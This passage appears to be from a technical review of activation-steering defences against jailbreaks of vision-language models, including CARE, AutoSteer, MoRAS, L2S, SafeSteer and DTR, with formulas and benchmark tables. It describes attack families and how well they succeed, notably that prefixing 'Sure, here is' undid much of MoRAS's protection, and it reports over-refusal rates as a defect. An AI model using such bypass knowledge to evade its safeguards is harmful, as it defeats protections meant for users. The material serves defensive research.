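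### Removing text and visual subspaces: CARE

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARE, which removes directions associated with successful attacks instead of adding one that promotes refusal. They collected attack inputs that had led Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision to give harmful replies, along with ordinary photographs that had not. They chose middle layers where blocking the computation made attacks more successful.

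Within those layers, they applied generalised eigenvalue decomposition separately to activations at image tokens and at text tokens, using the eighth of the tokens that seemed most relevant. The top 256 directions from the image tokens form a visual subspace, and those from the text tokens form a text subspace. For each subspace, CARE replaces part of the activation with a harmless reference:

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h + βUUᵀh_benign

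The columns of U are the harmful directions, and β controls how much of the harmless activation to put back. CARE then averages the text and visual results, giving more weight to whichever changed the activation more.

The published formula, I − UUᵀ, removes the harmful component only if the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, which this decomposition does not guarantee. If the harmless activations have a variance of 1/4 along some axis, the corresponding vector can have length 2, and the formula then multiplies the component along that vector by 1 − 4 = −3 instead of 0. Fu and colleagues do not describe a correction, though their code may include one.

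They tested what each subspace contributes by leaving one out. The table shows attack success rates (%) for Qwen2.5-VL. The last two columns use adversarial images with a perturbation limit of 64/255, optimised to make the model produce either toxic text or answers to harmful instructions.

| Version | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Adversarial, toxic text | Adversarial, harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
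| No steering | 20.00 | 36.29 | 61.11 | 73.18 |
| Random subspace | 22.30 | 36.10 | 64.35 | 73.10 |
| Without text subspace | 14.30 | 17.46 | 15.51 | 27.45 |
| Without visual subspace | 10.71 | 26.73 | 46.13 | 30.17 |
| Full CARE | 6.55 | 8.72 | 4.60 | 10.68 |

Removing a random subspace did not help, so the choice of directions matters. Leaving the visual subspace out of the defense raised the success rate of toxic-text attacks from 4.60% to 46.13%. JailBreakV, which includes many text jailbreaks, was the only test where leaving out the text subspace raised attack success more than leaving out the visual one (from 6.55% to 14.30%, versus 10.71%). This contrast suggests that text and images carry different harmful signals. But for adversarial images aimed at harmful instructions, leaving out either subspace raised attack success by about the same amount.

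The "text" and "visual" subspaces are named for token positions, not for the source of the harm. Both come from the same attack inputs, and text tokens that follow an image can carry information about it. The adversarial images started as ordinary photographs, so they contain no visible danger. The large effect of the visual subspace therefore shows that it helps to counter altered pixels, but not that it represents danger in a picture.

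The paper gives inconsistent figures for LLaVA-OneVision's unsteered attack success rate on JailBreakV: 45.71% in the main comparison and 22.03% in the ablation. Fu and colleagues also found that CARE raised the refusal rate on OR-Bench requests, which are harmless but sound risky, from 15.09% to 21.9%, although the model still refused at most 2.5% of ordinary questions on three utility tests.

### Do the results conflict?

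Removing directions that distinguish harmful from harmless inputs makes models safer in CARE but less safe in Li and colleagues' safety-neuron study. The choice of inputs probably explains the difference. For CARE, Fu and colleagues used attacks that the model had answered, so their directions may reflect whatever kept it from refusing. The models in Li and colleagues' study refused many of the harmful inputs, so removing the resulting directions could remove part of the refusal signal.

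CARE also subtracts each group's average before comparing the variances, so it ignores any difference between the averages. In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 4 along the first axis, the ratio would still be 1 even if the two averages were far apart. CARE could therefore miss a refusal direction that a difference in means would find. Its subspaces may have little in common with the directions in MARS or SRT.

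The neuron and drift studies are easier to reconcile. Disabling neurons identified using text makes models refuse fewer harmful images, and adding a direction derived from refused text makes them refuse more of the risky image-text pairs. Both results are consistent with text and images sharing a trigger for refusal, whether or not models detect harm in both the same way.

Other work supports distinguishing between detecting harm and triggering refusal. *Compositional Unalignment* found that directions which detect combined image-text harm very well did not reliably control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that adding quite different directions has similar effects, so a successful steering vector need not be the signal the model normally uses. Text and images may not fully share the refusal trigger in every model, either. In two of the five models that Zhang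 and colleagues examined, a blank image changed refusal without a matching change in the text-derived signal.

Researchers still disagree somewhat about how to close the gap. Li and colleagues think it will probably require safety training applied directly to visual representations. MARS and SRT show that steering with signals from text can already help a lot, although steering can only act on dangers that the model represents internally.

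A more direct test, which none of the three studies reports, would be to disable the text neurons and ask the model whether a picture is dangerous. If it still answered correctly but no longer refused to help, the neurons would mainly serve to trigger refusal. If its answers became wrong, they would also help detect harm.

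## Scaling or switching refusal steering by estimated risk: AutoSteer and MoRAS

SRT adds the same vector to every input, while ASTRA and MARS decide whether to steer by projecting the activation onto the steering direction. Two other methods estimate the risk of a request separately and use the estimate to control the steering. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe AutoSteer, which switches refusal on when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Park, Seo and Choi (2025), in *Risk-Adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, scale the steering continuously with the estimated risk. They first called their method RAS and renamed it MoRAS in a 2026 revision.

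The switch comes from work on text-only language models. *SafeSwitch* (2025) adds a "refusal head" that makes a model more likely to refuse. Leaving the head on for every request would cause over-refusal, so a probe turns the head on only when it predicts an unsafe answer.

### How AutoSteer picks a layer and detects risk

AutoSteer starts with pairs of sentences, one safe and one toxic, that are otherwise worded alike. At each layer l, it subtracts the safe sentence's activation from the toxic one's to get a difference δ. It then averages the cosine similarity between the differences from N pairs:

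SAS(l) = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ cos(δᵢ, δⱼ), summed over all i < j

This "safety awareness score" is 1 if toxicity shifts activations in the same direction in every pair, and 0 if the shifts are at right angles to each other. AutoSteer uses the layer with the highest score, which was layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and layer 24 in Chameleon-7B, a model that turns images into tokens without a separate encoder.

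At that layer, a small network with 64 hidden units reads the activation h and outputs a risk score s between 0 and 1:

s = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Wu and colleagues trained this probe on 3,000 harmful requests from VLSafe and 3,000 safe ones. VLSafe's pictures are harmless, so the training data contained no harmful pictures.

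A consistent difference does not guarantee an accurate probe. In LLaVA-OneVision, probes at layers 4 and 8 detected harmful text better than the one at layer 20. But when only the image was harmful, as when a pornographic or violent photograph came with a neutral request, probes worked only at layers 16 and 20. The score therefore picked a good layer for images. In Chameleon, no layer gave a usable probe for such images. The harmless inputs in these tests were ordinary questions about everyday scenes, so even the successful results are only weak evidence of how probes would handle borderline pictures.

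### How AutoSteer produces a refusal

A language model chooses each token by comparing its final activation c with an output embedding e for every token in the vocabulary. The larger the dot product c·e, the likelier the token. AutoSteer changes the embeddings:

e′ = (I + εα(s)W)e, where α(s) = 1 if s ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

W is the refusal head, a matrix trained on 3,000 harmful VLSafe requests. The constant ε sets the strength, and the threshold τ is normally 0.5. Changing every embedding this way has the same effect as multiplying the final activation by (I + εWᵀ), so AutoSteer is a form of steering. But because it acts after the last layer, it can only change which words come out, not how the decoder processes the request.

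Comparing AutoSteer with an always-on refusal head separates failures to detect harm from failures to refuse. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the table gives attack success rates (%) for harmful text.

| Model and test | No steering | Head always on | AutoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, VLSafe | 60.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, ToViLaG+ | 44.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Chameleon, VLSafe | 67.8 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
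| Chameleon, ToViLaG+ | 51.6 | 17.2 | 18.8 |

In LLaVA-OneVision, most of the remaining failures come from the probe, because the head stops nearly every attack when it is on. In Chameleon, the head itself fails on about one request in six even when it is always on, so a better probe would not help.

Raising ε doesn't solve this. Chameleon's attack success rate stopped falling at an ε of about 0.15, and beyond that its answers began to break down. When asked how to cause chaos with bananas, it produced a stream of warnings that bananas "pose a serious threat to society". In another example, about stealing skis, it gave more detailed harmful advice as steering increased, then refused, then gave unsafe advice again.

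### Why MoRAS adds a caption

Park and colleagues argue that VLMs misjudge risk because they attend too little to the dangerous part of an image. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" with pictures of safe objects, such as chairs, and unsafe ones, such as explosives. Attention from the text to the object was weak for both kinds of object. Activations at the last input token also separated the two groups poorly, with the group averages close together relative to the spread within each group.

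Adding a one-sentence description of the image clearly improved the separation, while adding a safety instruction barely helped. Using both worked best. The description also strengthened attention to the object, which Park and colleagues think explains the improvement.

A simpler explanation for part of this is that a description containing the word "bomb" lets the decoder detect the danger from text, regardless of any change in its attention to the image. When Park and colleagues kept the description but removed the image, separation became worse, so the image still contributes something. But the same test on attack success, discussed below, suggests that most of the effect comes from the text.

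### From first words to a risk score

MoRAS assesses each request in two steps before it answers:

1. The VLM describes the image in one sentence, reading out any text and outlining "any safety-critical context".
2. The VLM receives the image again with a safety instruction, the description and the original request. It generates three tokens of a reply, and MoRAS compares them with the way the model begins its refusals.

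To get a reference for the comparison, Park and colleagues gave the model 50 harmful text requests written by GPT-4 and averaged its last-layer activations at each of the first three response tokens. They call these averages μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ "unsafe prototypes", but "refusal prototypes" would be more accurate, because the activations come from the start of the model's replies to requests it normally refuses.

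Let yₙ be the model's probabilities for the nth response token, and pₙ the probabilities that the prototype μₙ gives. The similarity S is:

S = cos(Σ γⁿ⁻¹yₙ, Σ γⁿ⁻¹pₙ), summed over n = 1, 2, 3

With γ = 0.3, the three tokens have weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.09, so the first word matters most. A sigmoid then turns S into a risk score:

r = σ(β(S − S_b))

S_b is a baseline computed from 100 calibration requests, and β sets the steepness so that r is about 0.99 when S = 1. (Park and colleagues write α for β.) For LLaVA-1.5-7B, S_b is 0.712 and β is 15.955.

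Finally, MoRAS goes back to the original request, without the description or safety instruction. At each of the first three response tokens, it moves the last-layer activation xₙ towards the prototype:

x′ₙ = xₙ + r(μₙ − xₙ) = (1 − r)xₙ + rμₙ

At r = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at r = 1 the prototype replaces it entirely. Because no layer follows, MoRAS in effect writes the first words of a refusal and lets the model continue from there. At some intermediate settings, one model's answer began "It'm difficult" and another's began "As'm sorry", apparently because the first word came from the ordinary answer and the second from the refusal.

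### A chair and a bomb

Suppose a user asks how to make the item in an image, once when the image shows a chair and once when it shows a bomb. The probabilities and AutoSteer scores below are invented for illustration, but S_b and β are the real values for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

AutoSteer's probe gives the chair prompt a risk score of 0.03 and the bomb prompt a score of 0.92. The head stays off for the chair prompt, and the model starts its instructions with "To". For the bomb prompt, suppose the dot products are initially 5 for "To" and 3 for "I", the start of "I'm sorry". The head changes them to 4 and 6. If only these two tokens are considered, the probability of "I" rises from 12% to 88%.

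For MoRAS, suppose the prototypes give "I", "'m" and "sorry" with certainty.

| | Chair | Bomb |
|---|---|---|
| First token | "To" 70%, "I" 30% | "To" 10%, "I" 90% |
| Next two tokens | "make", "a" | "'m", "sorry" |
| Similarity S | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Risk score r | 0.003 | 0.99 |

MoRAS moves the activations for the chair request 0.3% of the way to the prototypes and those for the bomb request 99% of the way. The safety instruction also makes the model somewhat inclined to refuse the chair request, but the sigmoid removes nearly all of that effect.

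### Missed detections and false alarms

In AutoSteer, the size of a probe's error makes no difference once the score is on the wrong side of τ. If the probe had given the bomb 0.10, the head would have stayed off and the user would have got the unsteered model's answer. If it had given the chair 0.60, the model would have been steered towards refusal as strongly as for the bomb.

Lowering τ makes AutoSteer stop more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Suppose a typographic attack scores 0.35 and a harmless question about sharpening a knife scores 0.40. AutoSteer allows both at τ = 0.5 and stops both at τ = 0.3, and no threshold would stop only the attack, because it scores lower than the harmless question.

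Park and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, ran the published comparison of different thresholds. Lowering τ reduced both attack success on SPA-VL, a set of harmful questions about images, and scores on MM-Vet. They kept τ at 0.5. Wu and colleagues found that the probe's scores were usually very close to 0 or 1, which limits what tuning τ can achieve. One input that led to an unsafe answer scored 0.0007, and a threshold low enough to catch it would probably catch many harmless requests too.

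MoRAS can make partial errors. If it described the bomb as a metal device and S were 0.60, r would be 0.14, and the model would probably answer. If S for the chair were 0.80, r would also be 0.80, and the model would probably refuse. In Park and colleagues' examples from four models, refusals generally began at a strength of about 0.4 for a harmful request and 0.6 for a harmless one. A false alarm can also make the model say something untrue. At full strength, LLaVA-1.5-7B replied that it could not determine whether a cat or a dog in a picture was larger, though it had answered without steering.

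### AutoSteer and MoRAS on the same attacks

Park and colleagues ran AutoSteer, MoRAS and ASTRA on LLaVA-1.5-13B. The first five numeric columns in the table are attack success rates (%), and higher MM-Vet scores are better. JOOD mixes harmful and harmless material to hide a request's intent.

| Method | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JOOD | Adversarial images | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
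| None | 40.8 | 61.6 | 41.0 | 48.7 | 34.5 | 35.6 |
| AutoSteer | 9.1 | 56.2 | 35.4 | 27.7 | 5.4 | 35.5 |
| ASTRA | 35.1 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 43.3 | 18.6 | 34.8 |
| MoRAS | 3.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 35.1 |

AutoSteer does almost as well as MoRAS on adversarial images, where the typed request is harmful, but it hardly helps on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, where the typed request is harmless. This is expected from a probe trained only on harmful text.

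Wu and colleagues did not test MM-SafetyBench because they say it mainly pairs toxic text with harmless images and so overlaps with VLSafe. This description is wrong, since the harm in MM-SafetyBench is mostly in the images. They also say that the probe generalises well to harmful images, but their own results for Chameleon contradict this, and in LLaVA-OneVision the probe generalised well at only two of the layers they tested.

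The first version of the MoRAS paper reports that the method also reduced attack success on FigStep in other models, from 52.4% to 1.2% in Qwen-VL-Chat and from 22.6% to 4.0% in InternLM-XComposer-2.5. But all the models in both studies date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may refuse many of these attacks without steering.

The methods differ most in over-refusal. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AutoSteer raised the refusal rate from 4.0% to 62.4% for harmless XSTest questions and from 23.4% to 89.3% for risky-sounding OR-Bench questions. MoRAS raised them only to 7.2% and 27.7%. AutoSteer lowered the model's MM-Vet score by just 1.2 points.

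Park and colleagues had to train AutoSteer's probe and refusal head for LLaVA-1.5 themselves, and Wu and colleagues might have got better results with their own training. In Wu and colleagues' tests, AutoSteer kept general accuracy close to the original model's. But Park and colleagues used the original AutoSteer implementation for LLaVA-OneVision, and it lowered the MM-Vet score from 52.8 to 47.5, while MoRAS lowered it to 50.8.

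Neither test includes images. MoRAS could have more trouble with harmless pictures that look dangerous, because a model asked to outline anything safety-critical in a photograph of a kitchen may well mention the knives.

### What each part of MoRAS contributes

Answering the expanded request, with its description and safety instruction, is about as safe as using the full MoRAS method. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success was 3.5% on MM-SafetyBench and 7.1% on SPA-VL with this first stage alone, and 4.1% and 8.3% with all the stages. But the MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 28.6 with the first stage alone and stayed at 30.5 with the full method. The scoring and steering therefore mainly keep the safety instruction from making ordinary answers worse.

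When Park and colleagues removed the image from the risk assessment and kept only its description, attack success on MM-SafetyBench was 14.0%, compared with 40.1% without any defence. On FigStep it was 6.0%, compared with 59.3%. The text alone accounts for about 70% of MoRAS's reduction in attack success on the first benchmark and more than 90% on the second. Insufficient attention to the image may be a real problem, but MoRAS, like ShiftDC, largely avoids it by turning the image into words.

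Risk-adaptive steering gains little from its continuous scale. Replacing the sigmoid with an on-off switch raised attack success from 4.1% to 5.4% on MM-SafetyBench and from 8.3% to 9.4% on SPA-VL, while the MM-Vet score did not change. The sigmoid's small advantage may come from a slightly lower threshold, since the switch turns on at r = 0.5 but harmful requests can already trigger refusals at a strength of about 0.4.

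Fixed strengths show the same sudden change. In the revised paper's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first three numeric columns give attack success rates (%) and the last two give utility scores.

| Strength r | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.2 | 59.3 | 40.1 | 30.5 | 69.5 |
| 0.25 for every input | 38.1 | 56.4 | 38.1 | 30.1 | 68.6 |
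| 0.5 for every input | 18.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 23.9 | 65.5 |
| 0.75 for every input | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Set by risk score | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 30.5 | 69.5 |

A quarter of the full correction has very little effect, and three-quarters makes the model nearly useless. An intervention this blunt needs an estimate of risk, but the estimate only has to put each input on the correct side of a fairly narrow range.

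Park and colleagues also compared their correction with an ordinary difference in means between harmful and harmless text. At the last layer, 26.8% of SPA-VL attacks succeeded with the difference in means, compared with 7.6% with MoRAS. They attribute the lower rate to MoRAS's direction, which varies with the input. But the two corrections also differ in length, and only MoRAS's is guaranteed to end at the prototype when r = 1, so the comparison can't establish that the direction caused the improvement.

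### Speed and an attack on the first words

AutoSteer's probe adds very little computation because it reads an activation that the model computes anyway. MoRAS processes the input three times and, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, generates about 25 extra tokens, 22 for the description and 3 for the assessment. This overhead is small compared with that of defences that write a complete answer and then check it, since the model's unsteered answers on SPA-VL averaged 199 tokens. For a yes-or-no question about a picture, though, the description would be much longer than the answer.

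MoRAS is also quick to set up. Park and colleagues set it up for LLaVA-1.5-7B in less than 1.5 minutes on one H200 GPU, compared with about 36 minutes for AutoSteer and nearly eight hours for ASTRA, which has to create adversarial images first. Testing the probe took 25 of AutoSteer's 36 minutes. Changing the source of MoRAS's harmful requests or its calibration data had little effect on the results.

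Judging risk by the first three words of a reply has a weakness, because a user can ask for particular words. When Park and colleagues added an instruction to the MM-SafetyBench requests to answer with "Sure, here is", the attack success rate with MoRAS rose from 2.6% to 28.9%. They present this as a good result because it was the lowest rate among the defences they tested, and the undefended model's rate was 44.2%. But the instruction undid most of the protection, probably because it changed the opening words of the trial reply and so lowered the risk score.

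## Computing a separate intervention for each input: L2S, SafeSteer and token reweighting

AutoSteer and MoRAS vary how strongly they steer, but they always steer towards refusal. Refusal suits a request for help with a crime, but it suits a question about chest pain much less well, because a good answer would give general information and tell the user to see a doctor. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan et al., 2025) argues that a single average vector can't produce both kinds of answer. Its method, L2S, predicts a different vector for each input.

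### Why one average vector can fail

Suppose moving an activation by (4, 0) produces a refusal, and moving it by (0, 4) produces a referral to an expert. If three-quarters of the training examples call for refusal and the rest call for referral, the average vector is (3, 1). Adding this vector moves a medical question three times as far towards refusal as towards referral. It also moves a request about fraud slightly towards recommending a financial adviser.

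To get a suitable vector for each training example, Parekh and colleagues add two contrasting completions to the request. T⁺ shows the desired behaviour and T⁻ the undesired one. They then subtract the last-token activations at a middle layer:

z = h(image, request + T⁺) − h(image, request + T⁻)

Parekh and colleagues wrote separate completions for harmful activities, for legal and financial advice, and for health advice. For harmful activities, T⁺ treats the request as harmful and T⁻ treats it as safe. For the advice questions, T⁺ treats the question as one for a human expert. Adding αz to the activation of each generated token steers the answer towards the desired behaviour. They call this prompt-to-steer (P2S). Only vectors from the same pair of completions were very similar to each other, much as in the example above.

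P2S only works if someone has already chosen the right pair for the request. L2S avoids this by training a small network g to predict z from c, the activation at the last input token. Training minimises the average of ‖z − g(c)‖², and steering then uses the prediction:

h′ = h + αg(c)

The network has one hidden layer of 100 units. In the safety experiments, it takes its input from layer 30 and steers layer 15. It can use a later layer to steer an earlier one because L2S changes only the generated tokens, after the model has processed the whole input. SteerVLM also trains a small module to predict a vector for each input, according to *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026).

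### Refusals and referrals with L2S

Parekh and colleagues used 1,531 MM-SafetyBench requests in which the image combines a generated picture with text. They trained on 80% and tested on the rest. Llama Guard estimated the probability that each reply was unsafe. The unsafe score is the share of replies whose probability is above a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0.5 upwards. For the legal, financial and health questions, they searched the replies for phrases such as "consult a" or "seek legal advice". Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the quality of replies from 0 to 9.

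The table includes two average vectors. One is the average of the vectors from all three pairs of completions, and the other uses the harmful-activity pair for every request.

| Steering | LLaVA-1.5 unsafe (%) | LLaVA-1.5 referrals (%) | LLaVA-1.5 quality | Qwen2-VL unsafe (%) | Qwen2-VL referrals (%) | Qwen2-VL quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 25.0 | 6.92 | 28.7 | 18.4 | 7.23 |
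| Written instruction | 24.8 | 19.7 | 7.34 | 7.3 | 28.9 | 5.68 |
| Random vector | 18.3 | 22.4 | 6.36 | 20.4 | 1.3 | 7.91 |
| Average, all pairs | 16.1 | 32.9 | 6.61 | 9.3 | 40.8 | 7.61 |
| Average, harmful pair only | 8.9 | 27.6 | 6.42 | 4.6 | 31.6 | 7.62 |
| L2S | 8.2 | 39.5 | 6.56 | 5.8 | 59.2 | 7.78 |
| P2S | 9.4 | 38.2 | 6.49 | 4.7 | 56.5 | 7.95 |

Averaging all the vectors weakened the effect on harmful requests, as predicted. L2S avoided this and also produced the most referrals. The referral rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 76, so on LLaVA, L2S produced 30 referrals and the averaged vector produced 25, a difference that could be chance. On Qwen2-VL the difference is more convincing, at 45 to 31.

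L2S was no better at preventing harmful answers than the average vector from the harmful pair alone. On LLaVA the difference was not significant (p = 0.75), and on Qwen2-VL the average vector did slightly better, although the paper says L2S outperforms all other baselines for all behaviours. A random vector also produced nearly half of the drop in LLaVA's unsafe score, so some of the benefit probably comes from disrupting the answer.

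These results suggest that L2S helps mainly by choosing the right kind of behaviour, and much less by tailoring the vector to the request. A classifier that picked one of three average vectors might do about as well, but Parekh and colleagues did not test this. They did find that vectors from the same pair clustered by subject, so there is further information for the network to learn, but it is unclear whether learning it improves the answers.

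In one published failure, the steered model's reply was safe but irrelevant to the request and included invented details. In another, about insurance fraud, the model briefly discussed how to avoid getting caught and then advised against fraud. Parekh and colleagues saw such failures with every steering method they tried. Steering with the average from the harmful pair often made the model treat ordinary questions, such as one about financial stability, as dangerous.

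### Learning when to do nothing

Parekh and colleagues also trained L2S on VLGuard, with a target vector of zero for safe requests so that the network learns to leave harmless inputs alone. Zhu and colleagues' null-space method tries to guarantee this algebraically.

L2S left 87.4% of LLaVA's answers to safe requests exactly the same, compared with 5.2% for the average vector. For those requests, Gemini preferred the L2S answers 71.8% of the time. An unchanged answer is a stricter standard than an unchanged benchmark score, so this is good evidence that the network can learn when not to steer. The evidence about safety is weaker because the unsteered model's unsafe score was only 2.98%. L2S reduced it to 1.37% and the average vector to 1.40%, and both lowered response quality by more than a point. The training and test requests also came from the same dataset, which makes safe requests easier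 to recognise.

### Hallucinated objects

The case for separate vectors is stronger for hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't in the image. The POPE benchmark consists of questions about whether a given object is in the image. T⁺ begins with the correct answer and T⁻ with the wrong one, so the right direction depends on the image as well as the question. The table shows accuracy (%) on POPE's three subsets, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen.

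| Model and subset | No steering | Written instruction | Average vector | L2S | P2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 82.7 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 89.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, popular | 80.4 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 88.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 76.8 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2-VL, random | 91.8 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 99.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, popular | 89.3 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 91.1 | 99.1 |
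| Qwen2-VL, adversarial | 87.9 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 98.9 |

L2S beat the average vector in all six rows, but often by only a point or two. On LLaVA's "popular" subset, a plain instruction to examine the image carefully did better. P2S looks impressive because it uses the correct answer to build its vector, so it isn't a usable method. (The paper also reports F1 scores, but each one equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy, so they add no information.)

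L2S lowered both measures of hallucinated objects by about one point in captions of 500 photographs. Gemini chose the steered captions 64.2% of the time.

### Rebuilding the vector in a safety subspace: SafeSteer

Zeng and colleagues object to average vectors for another reason. They argue that averaging ignores differences between inputs and leaves noise in the result. Their method, SafeSteer, begins with a raw vector for each input, which is the change in activation when a safety prefix s, such as "As an AI assistant", accompanies the request:

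v_raw = h(image, request + s) − h(image, request)

Before deployment, Zeng and colleagues collect raw vectors from harmful and harmless inputs and stack them as the rows of a matrix. They then apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds a few perpendicular directions that together account for as much of the rows as possible. The top directions form the columns of B and span what they call the safety subspace. For a new input, SafeSteer splits the raw vector into a part inside this subspace and a remainder, then enlarges the first and shrinks the second:

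v_proj = BBᵀv_raw

v_final = γ₁v_proj + γ₂(v_raw − v_proj), where γ₁ > 1 and 0 ≤ γ₂ < 1

Suppose the subspace is the horizontal axis and v_raw = (3, 1). The part inside the subspace is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). With γ₁ = 1.5 and γ₂ = 0.5, the rebuilt vector is (4.5, 0.5), which points 6° from the axis instead of 18°. SafeSteer later divides the vector by its length, so only the change in direction affects the result.

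This method may be closer to averaging than it sounds. Zeng and colleagues do not describe subtracting the average before the decomposition, so if most raw vectors point roughly the same way, the first direction will be close to the average vector. Five directions worked best on LLaVA-1.5, and adding more made both safety and utility worse.

### Steering harmless inputs the other way

A classifier reads the last-token activations from several late layers and estimates the probability p that the input is malicious. SafeSteer uses p to set both the strength and the sign of the steering:

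α = α₀(2p − 1)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ v_final / ‖v_final‖

On LLaVA-1.5, Zeng and colleagues set α₀ to 1 and steered the first 30 generated tokens at around layer 15. Steering is strong unless p is near 0.5. If p = 0.98, SafeSteer adds a vector 0.96 times as long as the activation and puts the safety prefix at the start of the response. If p = 0.02, it subtracts a vector of the same length and leaves out the prefix.

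Zeng and colleagues intend the negative steering to make harmless answers more informative. But it also makes missed attacks more dangerous than they are with AutoSteer, which leaves the model unsteered in those cases. If SafeSteer's classifier gives an attack a p of 0.1, α is −0.8, and the method pushes the model away from caution.

Zeng and colleagues compared SafeSteer with ASTRA on eight attacks. SafeSteer reduced average attack success from 62.8% to 5.9% on LLaVA-1.5, from 25.6% to 1.8% on MiniGPT-4 and from 24.4% to 3.7% on Qwen2.5-VL. MM-Vet scores for the three models went from 28.1 to 29.8, from 23.3 to 23.0 and from 52.6 to 52.5, respectively. ETA, a defence that checks answers and corrects unsafe ones, did almost as well on MiniGPT-4 (3.1%) and Qwen2.5-VL (5.0%), but it was much slower.

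The ablation on LLaVA-1.5 adds one part at a time. Each row includes everything above it.

| Version | Successful attacks, out of 320 | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 201 | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 68 | 9.2 |
| Classifier decides when to use the prefix | 68 | 27.8 |
| Raw steering vector | 43 | 28.0 |
| Vector rebuilt in the subspace | 35 | 29.7 |
| Strength adjusted by p | 19 | 29.8 |

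Most of the protection comes from the text prefix, which stopped 133 of the 182 attacks that the full method stopped. The classifier then restored nearly all the utility lost by adding the prefix. Rebuilding the vector, which Zeng and colleagues present as their core innovation, stopped only 8 more attacks, though it raised the MM-Vet score by 1.7 points. They did not test steering without the prefix, so the effect of steering alone is unknown.

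The classifier is therefore crucial, but its test was easy. Zeng and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.995, so a randomly chosen attack nearly always scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. But the harmless inputs were ordinary MM-Vet questions, so we don't know how the classifier would score harmless requests that look risky.

### Lowering the weight of image tokens: DTR

An image affects an answer only through its tokens, so another option is to weaken the tokens that move the model away from refusal. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) introduced DTR, which does this in the key-value cache, where the decoder stores information from earlier tokens for use in processing later ones.

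DTR first computes a difference in means, d, from 32 harmless and 32 harmful typed requests. Jiang and colleagues call d the refusal direction, but they subtract the harmful average from the harmless one, so it points away from refusal. DTR then gives every image token a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and adjusts the weights w to reduce this loss:

L(w) = f(w)·d / ‖d‖ + λ‖f(w) − f(1)‖

Here f(w) is the last-token activation with the new weights, and f(1) is the original. Minimising the first term moves the activation towards refusal, and the second term penalises any change, with λ = 0.1. Suppose the original projection onto d is 4, and lowering some weights reduces it to 2.5 while moving the activation 2 units. The loss falls from 4 to 2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7, so the change is worthwhile. If the same reduction in projection moved the activation 20 units, the loss would rise to 2.5 + 2 =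 4.5.

DTR has no classifier and applies this process to every image. It relies on harmless requests being harder to shift far towards refusal than attacks are. Jiang and colleagues found such a difference between 100 HADES attacks and 100 MM-Vet questions, but the two sets differ in much more than harmfulness.

The optimisation stops after four steps. The AdamW optimiser typically changes each weight by about the learning rate at every step, so at a rate of 0.01, a weight would only fall from 1 to about 0.96. Small changes to hundreds of tokens can still add up when they all follow the gradient, as small pixel changes do in an adversarial image. DTR can also delete the lowest-weighted tokens, and Jiang and colleagues recommend deleting 20%. Varying this share from 0% to 50% made little difference to attack success.

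The table gives results for a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2. The first three numeric columns are attack success rates (%) judged by GPT-4o, and the last two are scores on parts of MM-Vet. The HADES images combine pictures, text and altered pixels.

| Defence | HADES | MM-SafetyBench, picture with text | JailBreakV, blank image | Recognition | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 74.5 | 27.7 | 50.3 | 29.2 |
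| AdaShield | 17.6 | 13.6 | 7.3 | 36.2 | 18.5 |
| ShiftDC | 16.8 | 13.6 | 23.6 | 44.7 | 23.4 |
| DTR | 15.9 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 50.3 | 23.8 |

DTR's advantage over AdaShield's written instruction is mostly in utility. DTR's maths score still fell by nearly a fifth, though Jiang and colleagues call its losses on maths "negligible". On the newer Llama 4 Scout, DTR reduced attack success on the same HADES images only from 11.2% to 8.4%.

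Jiang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about DTR and alters the pixels to reduce how far DTR can move the model towards refusal. On 50 HADES examples, this attack succeeded 68% of the time without DTR and 18% with it, compared with 32% and 12% for the original attack. Keeping an image from triggering DTR seems to limit how much the image can weaken refusal, though 50 examples of one attack aren't enough to confirm this.

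### More refusals, but few harmful answers to prevent

DTR also changed how the model responded to openly harmful text. Jiang and colleagues tested this on VLGuard by counting the replies without a refusal phrase and, separately, the replies that GPT-4o judged harmful.

| Input | No refusal phrase, unsteered → DTR (%) | Judged harmful, unsteered → DTR (%) |
|---|---|---|
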